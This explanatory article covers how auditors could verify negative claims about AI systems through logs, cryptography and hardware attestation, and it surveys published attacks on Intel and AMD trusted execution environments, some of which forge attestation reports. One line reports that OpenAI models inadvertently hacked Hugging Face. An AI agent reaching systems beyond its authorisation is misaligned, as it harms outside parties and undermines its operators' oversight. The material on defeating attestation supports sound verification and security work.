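# Proving what an AI system did not access or transmit

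## What does it mean to prove that an AI system did not do something?

A negative claim about an AI system is a statement that something did not happen, for example that the system sent no data out, took no action without permission, or learned nothing from certain material. Developers and operators make such claims to customers, courts and regulators. The prover is the party that makes the claim and has to support it, and the verifier is the party that checks it. The methods for checking come from computer security, cryptography, statistics and arms control, where inspectors have long had to judge claims that a state is not building banned weapons.

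Three such claims are common. One is that no data left the system. A company that runs an AI service makes this claim to the people and firms whose documents it handles, and data protection authorities want to check it on their behalf. A case from outside AI shows how such an assurance can fail. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission (2025), TikTok told it throughout an inquiry that no European user data was stored on servers in China. In April 2025 TikTok reported that this was wrong and that it had discovered two months earlier that a limited amount of the data had been stored there. The regulator fined TikTok €530 million in May for unlawful transfers through remote access and for poor disclosure, not for the incorrect statement.

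Another claim concerns AI agents, which are models that call tools to run commands, open web pages, send email and make payments. The company that deploys an agent may claim that the agent made no unauthorised tool call. The customer whose accounts the agent can use wants to check that claim, and so do outsiders whose systems the agent could reach. The company cannot vouch for calls it has not noticed. In July 2026, models from OpenAI inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI later admitted that it could have reacted sooner, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

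The last claim is that a developer did not train a model on a named dataset. Authors and publishers want this assurance, and in one case they got it in writing. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had downloaded books from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi, and settled the authors' lawsuit for $1.5 billion. In the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), it represents that no part of either dataset was in the training corpus of any of its commercially released large language models. A judge gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026, according to The National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026). Anthropic's statement does not cover internal models or other copies of the same books. Anthropic holds scanned copies too, so it could have trained on a scan of a title that is in LibGen without making the statement false. The agreement also requires Anthropic to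 destroy the downloaded files and certify to the authors' lawyers that it has done so. Certifying this is another negative claim, that no copies of those files remain.

None of these provers is necessarily lying, and TikTok corrected itself. But each has money or reputation at stake, and people who design verification systems plan for the possibility that a prover is dishonest. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines how states could check one another's compliance with AI agreements, and assumes a party that tries to demonstrate its compliance while looking for ways around the checks. Cryptographers call such a party a covert adversary, meaning one that cheats whenever it expects to get away with it.

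### Why a negative is harder to support

A single record can prove that an event happened. If the bank has a record of a payment from the agent's account, the agent paid. To prove that the agent never paid, the prover has to account for every route a payment could have taken and have some reason to believe that the list of routes is complete.

Harack and colleagues describe this as an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, just as it can prove that it has nuclear weapons by detonating one. To show that it lacks the capability, it has to hand over a great deal of varied evidence, and even then it can hardly show that no hidden team exists. Inspectors therefore start from declarations, because they can test a finite list of sites, machines or processes. They also look for omissions and contradictions, and they can count a scarce input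 such as computing power. The more of a known stock the declared work accounts for, the less is left for undeclared work.

Proof that an AI system did not do something cannot be certain. George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, told Congress in 1988 that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", and defended the missile treaty then before it by arguing that its layers of checks were good enough. Some claims cannot be checked at all, such as a statement about intent that has no observable consequence. An operator could support its claim well by opening every file and log to an auditor, but this would expose its customers' data and its own trade secrets.

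### Accurate, rule-following, complete

Verification starts from declarations. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, judges a declaration by its accuracy, policy-adherence and completeness. Suppose an operator supplies a list of 400 tool calls that it declares its agent made on a job. The list is accurate if those calls happened as described, adheres to policy if the agent had permission for each of them, and is complete if the agent made no other calls.

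Gloria Z considers data centres, where an entry might state that a server ran model M on data X at a certain time and produced outputs Y. Completeness there means an upper bound on the computation that no entry covers. Establishing this bound is a more modest aim than proving that nothing is missing, and often the only realistic one.

A verifier can test accuracy by re-examining randomly chosen entries, and rule-following by comparing the entries with the rule. Neither test checks completeness, because both examine only what is on the list. TikTok's answer was incomplete because its account of where the data was stored left out some servers. Similarly, a developer's list of training files could be correct on every line and name no LibGen files, but still omit a folder.

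### Rules about one run and rules about many

How much a good record can establish also depends on the kind of rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) concluded that a monitor that only watches a program's steps and stops the program before it breaks a rule can enforce only safety properties. Basin and colleagues (2012) restate this as two conditions: the sequence of actions is enough to tell whether the system complied, and nothing bad happens at any point in a compliant run.

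A standard example is a ban on network traffic after a file read. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, write it as a condition on a single run, in which no step that writes to the network may come after a step that reads a file. A monitor needs only two states to enforce this, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it rejects any network write in the second. "The agent made no forbidden tool call" has the same form. Anyone with an accurate and complete list of the calls can check it without considering what the agent might have done in other runs, but such a list is hard to get. The lecture slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* give the conditions for a monitor that could supply one: it gets control at every relevant event, it can block the event, and nobody can tamper with it.

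"No information leaked" is a different sort of rule because checking it requires comparing runs of the system, including runs that never took place. Its classic version, noninterference, requires that users without access to secrets observe the same thing whatever users with access do. For every run, there must be another possible run with the secret inputs removed and the public events unchanged. Clarkson and Schneider coined the term "hyperproperty" for rules about the whole set of a system's possible runs.

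They illustrate the point with a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit h. It satisfies the rule that the possible outputs do not depend on the secret, since an observer may see either digit whatever h is. If the system is restricted so that it always outputs h, it does nothing that the original could not do, yet it reveals the secret every time. A log entry that reads "h was 1, output was 1" fits both systems, so even an accurate and complete log of that run cannot distinguish the leaking system from the other. The example also shows that removing behaviours from a system can break a rule about information flow, although it never breaks a single-run rule.

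Provers have two options. The first is to enforce a stricter rule that a monitor can check and that implies the one they want. Schneider notes that all monitors that purport to stop information flow work this way. For example, a system that sends nothing after opening a customer's file cannot pass on the contents in a message, but it cannot send harmless messages either. In the extreme case, the stricter rule forbids the system to do anything. The second option is to analyse the program instead of its logs, because the program's text determines every run it could have. Clarkson and Schneider give a proof technique for a large class of such rules, and *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys later tools, some of which monitor several runs together. But the verifier must then also know that the analysed program is the one that ran.

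The wording of a claim determines which kind of rule applies. "The server opened no connection to an outside address" is about one run, while "Nobody outside could learn anything about the data" is about information flow and covers even faint signals such as the timing of replies. Claims about training divide in the same way. Whether the training program read a LibGen file is a fact about one run, but whether LibGen influenced the model depends on what the model would have been without it. LibGen material can also reach the model indirectly, through summaries or text that another model wrote.

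### The cryptographic tools

Cryptography helps with the conflict between giving a full account and keeping secrets. Six of its tools matter here.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. Anyone can compute it, and the same data always gives the same hash. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that have the same hash. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, "hello" gives a hash that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Comparing hashes therefore reveals any change to a file, but it can't show that two files are nearly identical.

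The holder of a secret key can use it to put a digital signature on a message, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the holder signed it. If an operator signs the hash of its log for 3 March, it cannot later substitute another log under the same signature. The signature shows who vouched for the log, but the log could still be false.

A commitment lets the prover fix data now and reveal it later. The prover usually publishes a hash of the data mixed with a random number, which prevents outsiders from guessing the contents by hashing likely candidates. A developer could commit to its list of training files before training begins, then give the list and the random number to a court two years later. If the court recomputes the hash and it matches the published one, the court knows that the list has not changed.

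A Merkle tree does the same for large collections. The prover hashes every item, then hashes those hashes in pairs, repeating until one value, the root, remains. To show that a file belongs to a collection of about a million, the prover provides the file and 20 hashes, and the verifier recomputes the path to the root without seeing anything else. If the items are in a known sorted order, the prover can also show that an item is absent by producing the two neighbours it would fall between, but this proves only that the item is not in the list.

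An append-only log is a record that its operator can add to but cannot secretly delete from. In the simplest design, each entry contains the hash of the previous one. If the operator deletes tool call 57, the later hashes no longer match, and anyone who kept one of them will notice. This method can't detect a call that was never logged, because the omission leaves no gap in the record.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing more. Imagine a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind verifier who suspects that they are identical. He hides them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. The prover then tells him whether he swapped them. If she were guessing, her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be below one in a million, yet he still doesn't know which ball is red. An AI developer could use a zero-knowledge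 proof to show that a particular model produced a particular output while keeping the model secret. Gloria Z reports that this slows the model down by several orders of magnitude. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that blockchain developers often use "zero-knowledge" for any compact proof of correct computation, including proofs that hide nothing.

### What the verifier has to trust

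Several kinds of evidence can support a negative claim. The table ranks them by how much the verifier must trust the prover, from most to least.

| Evidence | What the verifier has to trust | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The prover's honesty, and its knowledge of its own systems | Anthropic's sentence about LibGen and PiLiMi |
| Log | That the prover's systems recorded every relevant event correctly | A signed list of an agent's tool calls |
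| Statistical test | The test's assumptions, and that the model under test is the model in question | A test of whether a model has seen a certain book |
| Attestation report | The chip's maker, the chip's resistance to attack, and a review of the code | A hash of the software on a server, signed by a key in its processor |
| Cryptographic proof | The mathematics, the proof software, and that the proved statement is the relevant one | A proof that a given model produced a given output |

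The middle of the order is debatable. A statistical test needs little cooperation from the prover, but it gives only a probability, and its assumptions may be hard to meet. An attestation report comes from a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates code and data from the machine's operator, so the verifier doesn't have to trust that operator. But Gloria Z argues that unless outsiders can audit the hardware, the verifier has to trust the chip vendors instead.

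Even an unsupported statement has some value when a false one carries a penalty. A proof can be almost beyond doubt and still fail to show what a system did not do. Allen and colleagues explain that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a prover has only a negligible chance of forging a certificate that a program turned a given input into a given output. Related techniques can establish that the input came from a certain website, but not that the website was right. Similarly, a flawless proof about one computation gives no information about a second computation on the machine next to it, so separate evidence is needed to show that every computation has been accounted for.

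Such a proof also assumes that the cryptography behind it is secure. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described AI-found attacks on HAWK, a newer signature scheme, and on a cut-down version of the widely used cipher AES, neither of which affected systems in use. Weaknesses in algorithms that are in use followed in December. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that unreleased models at both companies had found them. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the flaws do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards body NIST, to which both are moving their own systems by mid-2027. Negative claims are often disputed years after the event, so an operator that signs its logs today may have to sign them again under a newer scheme while the old signatures can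 still be trusted.

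## How does hardware attestation work, and what does a signed report establish?

Hardware attestation is meant to keep an operator from showing an auditor one program and running another. The processor hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a key that the operator cannot read. The verifier then checks the signature against certificates from the chip's maker.

### Shutting out the operator

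A cloud server runs a hypervisor, the software that creates virtual machines and shares the hardware among them. On an ordinary server, whoever controls the hypervisor can read everything in those virtual machines and change their code while it runs. A signed hash would prove little there, because the operator could load the approved program, obtain the signature and then alter it in memory. Attestation therefore depends on isolation, which a trusted execution environment (TEE) provides.

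*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how AMD's design keeps a virtual machine's data hidden from the hypervisor. A small separate processor on the chip, the AMD Secure Processor, generates a random encryption key for each virtual machine. The memory controller encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to memory and decrypts it when the virtual machine reads it back. The hypervisor never holds the key, so it can read only encrypted data. When the virtual machine pauses and the hypervisor takes over, the hardware also encrypts the values left in the processor's registers.

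A hostile hypervisor that cannot read encrypted memory could still tamper with it by putting back an older encrypted copy of a page or swapping two pages. SEV-SNP therefore keeps a table of which virtual machine each page belongs to and where it should appear. The hardware checks the table at every relevant memory access and raises a fault if the access does not match it.

The hypervisor still allocates processor time and memory, so it can stop a virtual machine at any time. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) notes that Intel leaves availability out of its security objectives for this reason. An auditor who receives no report therefore can't tell a breakdown from a refusal, and a regulator that relies on attestation has to decide in advance how to treat a missing report.

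### One program or a whole virtual machine

Intel's older design, SGX, protects a single program and leaves the operating system outside the trust boundary, so the verifier has relatively little code to review. But *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) states that difficult development, limited software compatibility and slow performance held back SGX's adoption.

Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, so existing software runs without changes. This enlarges the trusted computing base, so a flaw in the operating system or a careless administrator can undo the protection from inside. Schambach and colleagues give the example of Kubernetes, a common system for managing programs across many servers, whose administrator can enter a confidential virtual machine with an ordinary management command and full privileges. The hardware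 is still working as designed, because the design does not count the administrator as an outsider. Their own system, EnclaveX, releases decryption keys only to an individual program whose hash matches an approved value, which restores some of SGX's program-level protection inside the virtual machine.

### From the first page of memory to a signed report

On an AMD server, measurement starts while the Secure Processor is building the virtual machine. It loads the initial memory page by page and updates a running hash, or digest, each time:

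new digest = SHA-384(old digest, hash of the page, its address, its type, its permissions)

SHA-384 is a hash function in the same family as SHA-256, but with a longer output. Each digest is computed partly from the previous one, so the final value depends on every memory page and on their order. According to Asad and colleagues, the measurement in a typical launch covers the firmware, the Linux kernel and its command line, the small file system the kernel starts from, and the processor's starting state.

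*Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) describes how Intel TDX divides the record among several registers. One holds a hash of the virtual machine's firmware and stays fixed for the machine's lifetime. Software can add entries to four others while the machine runs by hashing the register's old value together with the new data, and nothing can remove an entry afterwards. If the kernel records a program before starting it, the program cannot erase that entry. But the registers do not show events that no software recorded.

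AMD fuses a secret into each chip during manufacture. The Secure Processor puts this secret and the version numbers of its firmware through a one-way function to produce the attestation key, which it uses to sign reports. Each chip therefore has its own key, and a firmware update gives it a new one. Someone who learns the key for an old, flawed version cannot work out the key for a later one.

Intel's process has an extra step, in which a special SGX program called the quoting enclave signs the reports of TDX virtual machines with an attestation key. A second key, which Intel has certified, certifies the attestation key. As *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out, trusting a TDX report therefore also requires trusting SGX.

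Software inside the virtual machine requests a report from the Secure Processor and supplies up to 64 bytes of its own data. The report is about a kilobyte long. It contains the measurement, the firmware versions, the launch settings and the supplied data, and the signature covers them all.

The 64 bytes link the report to a particular conversation. The verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, and the virtual machine includes it, so the operator cannot pass off an old report as a new one. The virtual machine can also include a hash of the public key that protects its connection to the verifier. Without this, the operator could answer from one machine while forwarding a genuine report from another. To include both values, the virtual machine hashes them together.

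The verifier also needs certificates, because a signature from an unknown key would prove nothing. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key for each processor family, and the intermediate key signs a certificate for each chip's attestation key at a given firmware version. The verifier should keep its own copy of the root certificate. If it downloads one each time, an attacker on the network could substitute a false root and a matching chain.

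### Bringing the GPU inside the boundary

Large language models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory outside the CPU's protection. A virtual machine can encrypt a file before sending it to a disk or network card, because those devices only store or carry it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that this does not work for a GPU, which has to decrypt the data to compute with it. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, added a confidential mode with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. This mode works only with a confidential virtual machine on the CPU.

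The GPU has its own attestation process. It has a fused identity key, and at start-up it derives an attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware. A checking program inside the virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce and receives a signed report with 64 measurement records. The program follows a chain of five certificates to Nvidia's root, checks with an Nvidia service whether any of them has been revoked, and compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes.

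The GPU and its driver in the virtual machine also agree on a shared secret, from which they derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic. Data passes between CPU and GPU through ordinary memory that the host can read, so the sender first encrypts or signs it. The GPU blocks the host from its protected memory and from most of its control registers. Gu and colleagues tested this on an H100 with about 4.2 million reads across the register range. In confidential mode, 99.78% of them returned zero, but 1,042 still returned values. They could not tell what those registers do, because Nvidia does not document them. Most of the system is closed, so they had to reconstruct it from driver code, patents and intercepted messages.

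Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation can also encrypt the links between GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured how the protection affects performance. The tests used one server with Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200 GPUs. Each workload ran on the same disks and GPUs, with and without TDX and the GPUs' confidential mode.

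| Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| Serving MiniMax-M2.7 on 4 GPUs | about 1.5% |
| Serving MiniMax-M2.7 on 8 GPUs | about 3% |
| Serving Qwen2.5-72B on 1 GPU, patched software | under 1% |
| Serving Qwen3-8B on 1 GPU, software as shipped | 34–39% |
| Training on 8 GPUs | 10–13% |

MiniMax-M2.7 has 229 billion parameters. Its figures come from 32 simultaneous requests, each with 1,024 tokens (pieces of text) of input and 2,048 of output. With outputs of only 256 tokens, the loss on eight GPUs rose to about 14%. The large loss in the fourth row comes from software that left the GPU idle after each token while the encrypted result travelled back to the CPU. The patches let the GPU start the next step during that transfer. The slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs is harder to avoid, and it accounts for the loss in training.

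Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which publishes attestation software. They did not measure how long attestation and start-up take, or test whether the protection holds. Schambach and colleagues found much larger losses, 35% to 63%, when serving an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H200, a late Hopper GPU. The two results are hard to compare because the hardware and software both differed, but the Blackwell figures show that software settings alone can cause similarly large losses. An operator serving a model on well-configured Blackwell servers can no longer convincingly cite speed as a reason to refuse attestation.

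### An auditor checks a report

Suppose an operator claims that its server runs a certain language model and keeps no copies of users' prompts, and an auditor wants to check this. The server has an AMD processor with SEV-SNP and one Nvidia GPU.

The verifier does most of her work before the report arrives, because she has to know which measurement to expect. She reviews the source code, builds the software herself and calculates the expected digest. This works only if the build is reproducible to the last byte, since even a different timestamp inside a file changes the hash. The measurement covers the initial memory, but the model is stored on a disk. To cover the model too, the operator can put the root of a Merkle tree over the disk's contents into the kernel's command line, which is included in the measurement. The kernel then checks each block against that root as it reads it, so a substituted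 model would either change the measurement or fail the kernel's check.

She then sends a nonce and receives the report, the certificates and the result of the GPU's attestation.

| Check | What it would catch |
|---|---|
| The root certificate matches the auditor's own copy | A false chain of certificates |
| Each certificate carries a valid signature, is in date and has not been revoked | A key that AMD never certified, or one it has withdrawn |
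| The chip's key verifies the report's signature | Any change to the report after signing |
| The report contains the nonce | An old report sent again |
| The report contains the hash of the connection's key | A genuine report forwarded from another machine |
| The measurement matches the expected digest | Different firmware, a different kernel or altered start-up settings |
| The launch settings forbid debugging | A virtual machine whose memory the host may inspect |
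| The firmware is recent enough and the required protections are on | A genuine chip with known weaknesses |
| The GPU's certificates, nonce and measurements pass | A counterfeit GPU, or one with altered firmware |

A program inside the virtual machine runs the GPU check. The auditor can rely on its result because the program is part of the software she reviewed and measured.

A valid signature shows that the report came from a genuine AMD chip, but the chip will sign a report for any software the operator loads, including a program that saves every prompt. The verifier must also compare the digest in the report with the expected digest to distinguish that program from the approved one.

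By the time a verifier finds a mismatch, the wrong software may already have handled users' data. On AMD hardware, the owner of the virtual machine can prevent this by signing the expected measurement in advance. The Secure Processor then refuses to complete a launch that does not match. Later reports identify the key that authorised the launch, so a verifier can keep a list of trusted signers instead of every approved measurement.

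If every check passes, the auditor knows that a genuine chip with acceptable firmware loaded the software she reviewed, and that her connection ends inside the virtual machine running it. These checks do not establish whether the operator kept copies of prompts.

### What a valid report leaves open

The nonce proves that the report is new, but the launch measurement in it was taken when the virtual machine started. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the kernel an hour after launch, the next report will contain the same measurement as before. TDX's runtime measurement registers reflect later changes only if the software records them. A more reliable approach is to leave little that can change. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), the whole application runs from a fixed, read-only image, and separate constraints limit which operations the running service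 will accept. Gloria Z describes similar designs that leave out remote login, command shells and tools for installing software. The auditor can review those limits along with the rest of the code, but they still depend on the kernel not being compromised.

The measurement can also omit settings. Suppose the program reads a "save prompts" option from a file on the network when it starts. Changing that option changes whether the program saves prompts, but leaves the code and its hash the same. Gloria Z considers such omissions perhaps the most likely failure, and auditors have found them in a real product. Unless the designers extend the measurement, it leaves out everything the virtual machine loads after booting, such as downloaded code. It can also include a safety filter that is on the disk but never runs.

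Measurements identify the code but don't show that it obeys a rule, even when they are complete and current. If the software contains a hidden backdoor, the chip measures the backdoored version correctly and signs the result. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes attestation for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. A rejected applicant could have an auditor confirm that the declared model and scoring rules processed the application unaltered, but the report would not show that the score was fair.

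The same limit applies to claims that no data left a system. Gloria Z imagines a user who runs an AI agent in a TEE at Amazon and confirms by attestation that it is the software the user chose. The agent, as programmed, sends its prompts to a language model at Anthropic. The hardware works and the report is valid, but the data has left the protected environment. To establish that a program sends nothing out, someone has to read its code, and attestation shows only that the server loaded this code. If the software is closed-source and an auditor cannot read the code, the auditor learns that a particular program started but not what it does.

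A report also covers only one virtual machine, and the same computer could be running another that nobody reported. This matters little to a user whose connection ends inside the attested virtual machine, but it matters a great deal to a regulator who wants to know everything the computer did.

### Trust in the chip's maker

Every check in the auditor's table depends on AMD's and Nvidia's keys. Anyone who held AMD's intermediate signing key could create an attestation key on a laptop, certify it and sign a report containing any measurement. The signatures would be valid even though no AMD chip was involved. Anyone who extracted the secret from one chip could also forge reports that appear to come from that chip, and researchers have done this with an older AMD generation.

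Asad and colleagues describe the arrangement as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one. This usually suits a company that rents a server, since AMD has little to gain from helping a cloud provider read a customer's files, but it seems less suitable between rival states. Gloria Z thinks that collusion by a chip maker may not be far-fetched when national security is at stake, and doubts that a state would accept evidence that depends only on companies based in the other party's country. One possible defence is to require keys from several parties. Another is to derive a chip's identity from tiny random variations in its circuits, so that the manufacturer does not have to generate and insert a secret.

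The guarantee also depends on who houses the machine. AMD's threat model treats the cloud company's hypervisor as hostile but assumes the company will not physically attack the hardware. A customer worried about a rogue administrator may accept that assumption. It is less suitable for proving what an AI system did not access or transmit, because the prover often owns the building and the servers, and the verifier then has to trust the prover not to tamper with the hardware.

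Open hardware is the main proposal for reducing the need to trust the chip's maker. OpenTitan is an open design for a root of trust, the small component that starts first, checks the next piece of software and holds a device's keys. Google developed it with others, and the non-profit lowRISC maintains it. Google announced in *OpenTitan shipping in production* (March 2026) that Chromebooks on sale contained the first such chip, made by Nuvoton, and that it expected to deploy the chip in its data centres later that year. *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation*, from the research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, describes laboratory work with Google and lowRISC to find weaknesses in the finished chip. A second generation is in development and is meant to add quantum-resistant signatures for attestation.

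Caliptra is more relevant to the servers that run large models. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia founded the project in 2022 to design a root of trust that chip makers can build into data-centre processors. Writing for Microsoft in *Caliptra 2.1*, Bryankel (2025) says that the project publishes its code, documentation and test results with each release, and that outside firms formally verify the design. Bryankel also reports broad adoption but names no product that contains Caliptra.

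Neither project publishes the design of a whole TEE. OpenTitan and Caliptra handle start-up, identity and keys, while the circuits that encrypt memory and separate virtual machines remain proprietary. A published design also doesn't prove that a factory built the chip to match it. Caliptra's documentation, from the industry group CHIPS Alliance, treats the block's physical integration into a chip as out of scope, and Gloria Z describes fabrication and the supply chain as still quite opaque. Even with an open design, some organisation has to certify each chip's key, and it could certify a false one.

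## Which published attacks have broken the hardware guarantees?

Researchers have repeatedly broken the protections of Intel's and AMD's server TEEs, sometimes with software alone and sometimes with less than $200 of parts. Some attacks let an outsider read protected data, and others let an outsider change protected data or code. The worst attacks for an auditor produce attestation reports with a valid signature but a false measurement.

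### Why forgery matters more than leakage

A flaw that leaks data from a confidential virtual machine does not invalidate every negative claim an auditor might check. Suppose an operator claims that its server runs approved software that saves no prompts and calls no outside tools. If a flaw lets the operator read the server's protected memory, the operator can copy the prompts, so they are no longer private. But the attestation report still identifies the software correctly, and the auditor can still rely on what the source code showed about tool calls.

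If the operator can forge reports, the auditor can't rely on anything learned from them. The operator can run any program on any machine and present a report for the approved program. The certificates, nonce and measurement will all pass the auditor's checks, and the operator can use the same stolen key to support any other claim about its software.

Forgery also casts doubt on past reports, because a signature does not show whether the key had already been stolen. If a regulator learns in 2027 that an operator could have extracted the key from its own machine in 2025, the regulator can no longer rely on any report from that machine since 2025, including the genuine ones.

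Some leaks expose the attestation key, which lets an attacker forge reports. An attack on integrity can have much the same effect, because the operator can change what the software does after it starts while the report still correctly identifies the software that started.

Most of these attacks require control of the hypervisor, control of the server's firmware or physical access to the server. A prover that owns its servers has all three, so these requirements do not reassure an auditor, though they may reassure a customer who is worried about outside attackers.

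### The early record of Intel SGX

Published attacks had broken Intel's SGX before anyone used it to support claims about AI. Foreshadow (2018) used only software on the machine to read the memory of protected programs, including attestation keys. Intel responded with processor updates and new keys. Plundervolt (2019) let an attacker with administrator rights corrupt protected computations, and Intel released an update that let owners disable the feature involved. In 2022, the survey SGX.Fail found that machines with known flaws still passed attestation as trusted months after the flaws became public.

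### Attacks that need only software

In 2025, engineers from Google and Intel spent five months examining version 1.5 of the TDX module, the Intel code that manages confidential virtual machines. They found five vulnerabilities and 35 lesser weaknesses, bugs and possible improvements, according to Intel's account of the work, *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026). They read the code by hand, wrote their own tools and used general AI products, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

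The most serious flaw, listed as CVE-2025-30513 in a public catalogue of security flaws, affected virtual machines that their owners had allowed to move between servers while running. SecurityWeek's *Google-Intel Security Audit Reveals Severe TDX Vulnerability Allowing Full Compromise* quotes Google's finding that a malicious host could gain access to the machine's entire decrypted state. The host could do this after attestation, when the customer had already checked the report and sent in its secrets. Intel had patched all five vulnerabilities by the time it announced the results in February 2026. In August, Intel (2026) released updates for further flaws in TDX modules, which it also rated high in severity.

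*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) broke the integrity of SEV-SNP on AMD processors up to and including fully patched Zen 5 chips. The attack requires control of the host and simultaneous multithreading to be enabled, a common setting that lets one processor core run two streams of instructions. The team recovered a private key from a protected virtual machine, bypassed its password check and gained administrator rights inside it. StackWarp doesn't forge attestation reports, but an operator who can become administrator of the approved virtual machine has little need to forge them. AMD issued updates that raise the version number in these reports, so a verifier can reject unpatched machines.

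*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, ETH Zurich) describes an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that lets an attacker read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and of the UEFI, the firmware that starts the computer, but does not need physical access. SEV-SNP is supposed to protect the virtual machine even when an attacker controls both. The team told AMD in August 2025, and AMD acknowledged the flaw as CVE-2025-54510. Tom's Hardware reports that the researchers confirmed the attack on Zen 5 server processors and that AMD's advisory lists firmware updates for older generations too.

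A related attack, *Mior* (2026), followed within months. Like the earlier attack, it targets the interconnect between the parts of an AMD processor, needs only software, and lets a malicious hypervisor read and alter memory and forge reports. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes another way for a malicious hypervisor to undermine SEV-SNP's integrity. Given these findings, a verifier who accepts a patched AMD server today should expect more vulnerabilities to be found.

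Other recent attacks leak data without forging anything. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to researchers who found that a malicious cloud host can infer sensitive data from TDX virtual machines. Intel says software inside the virtual machine can prevent this by following its published coding practices. *SKYFALL* describes how privileged software on the host was used to extract data from SEV-SNP virtual machines, a flaw AMD assigned CVE-2026-40671. Such attacks undermine a claim that nobody could read users' data more than a claim about which program ran.

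AMD's Milan processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP, link attestation keys to firmware versions through a root secret in the chip. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted that secret, which lets whoever holds it forge a report for any firmware version. An earlier team had extracted it in 2021 with physical access, but Shen and Qin used only software. They needed full control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, which an operator can do through the server's remote management controller.

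AMD received separate reports of the attack's two parts. For the part that runs unauthorised code on the Secure Processor, AMD asked for secrecy until May 12, 2026 and issued a security brief. For the part that extracts the root secret, AMD replied that no action was necessary, because an attacker must first run unauthorised code by exploiting a flaw that AMD had already disclosed.

AMD dealt with the original flaw in 2021 by relying on attestation, which let a verifier see which firmware a machine was running and reject the vulnerable version. But a forger with the root secret can make the report show a safe version when the machine is running the vulnerable one. AMD can't correct the start-up code in chips it has sold, because that code is fixed at manufacture. A cautious verifier can still refuse every report from a Milan processor, since AMD certifies each processor family under a separate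 intermediate key.

| Software attack | Access | Loss | Chips | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-30513 | Control of the host | Secrecy and integrity, even after attestation | Intel processors with TDX module 1.5 | Patch |
| StackWarp | Control of the host, with multithreading on | Integrity | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Processor and firmware updates |
| Fabricked | Control of the hypervisor and UEFI | Secrecy, integrity and truth of reports | AMD, confirmed on Zen 5 | Firmware updates |
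| Milan root secret | Control of the host and its firmware | Truth of reports, for any firmware version | AMD EPYC Milan | Security brief on one part, no action on the other |

### Attacks that need physical access

Data travels between a processor and its memory over a set of wires called the memory bus. An interposer is a small circuit board placed between the processor and memory to observe or alter that data. Until recently, specialists considered this work for well-funded laboratories. Chuang, Seto and colleagues note in *TEE.fail* that earlier research put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Four attacks published in 2025 and 2026 used equipment that cost between $50 and $1,000.

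The Battering RAM attack costs about $50 and works on servers with DDR4, the older of the two memory generations in common use. On Intel machines, it lets the attacker read and write the memory of SGX programs. On AMD machines, it gets around the firmware fixes for BadRAM, a memory attack published in December 2024. The Hacker News (2025) reports that an insider with limited physical access could use Battering RAM to compromise remote attestation and insert backdoors into protected workloads. According to KU Leuven (2025), the attack leaves no trace. The university's researchers, who took part in the work, named data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance programmes as possible routes to the hardware.

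WireTap also targets DDR4 servers, specifically those using SGX on Intel's third-generation Xeon processors. The equipment costs less than $1,000. The researchers obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an online essay by an engineer at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs. They used the key to forge a report that let them join the test network of the Secret Network blockchain, where they received the secret from which the network derives its encryption keys.

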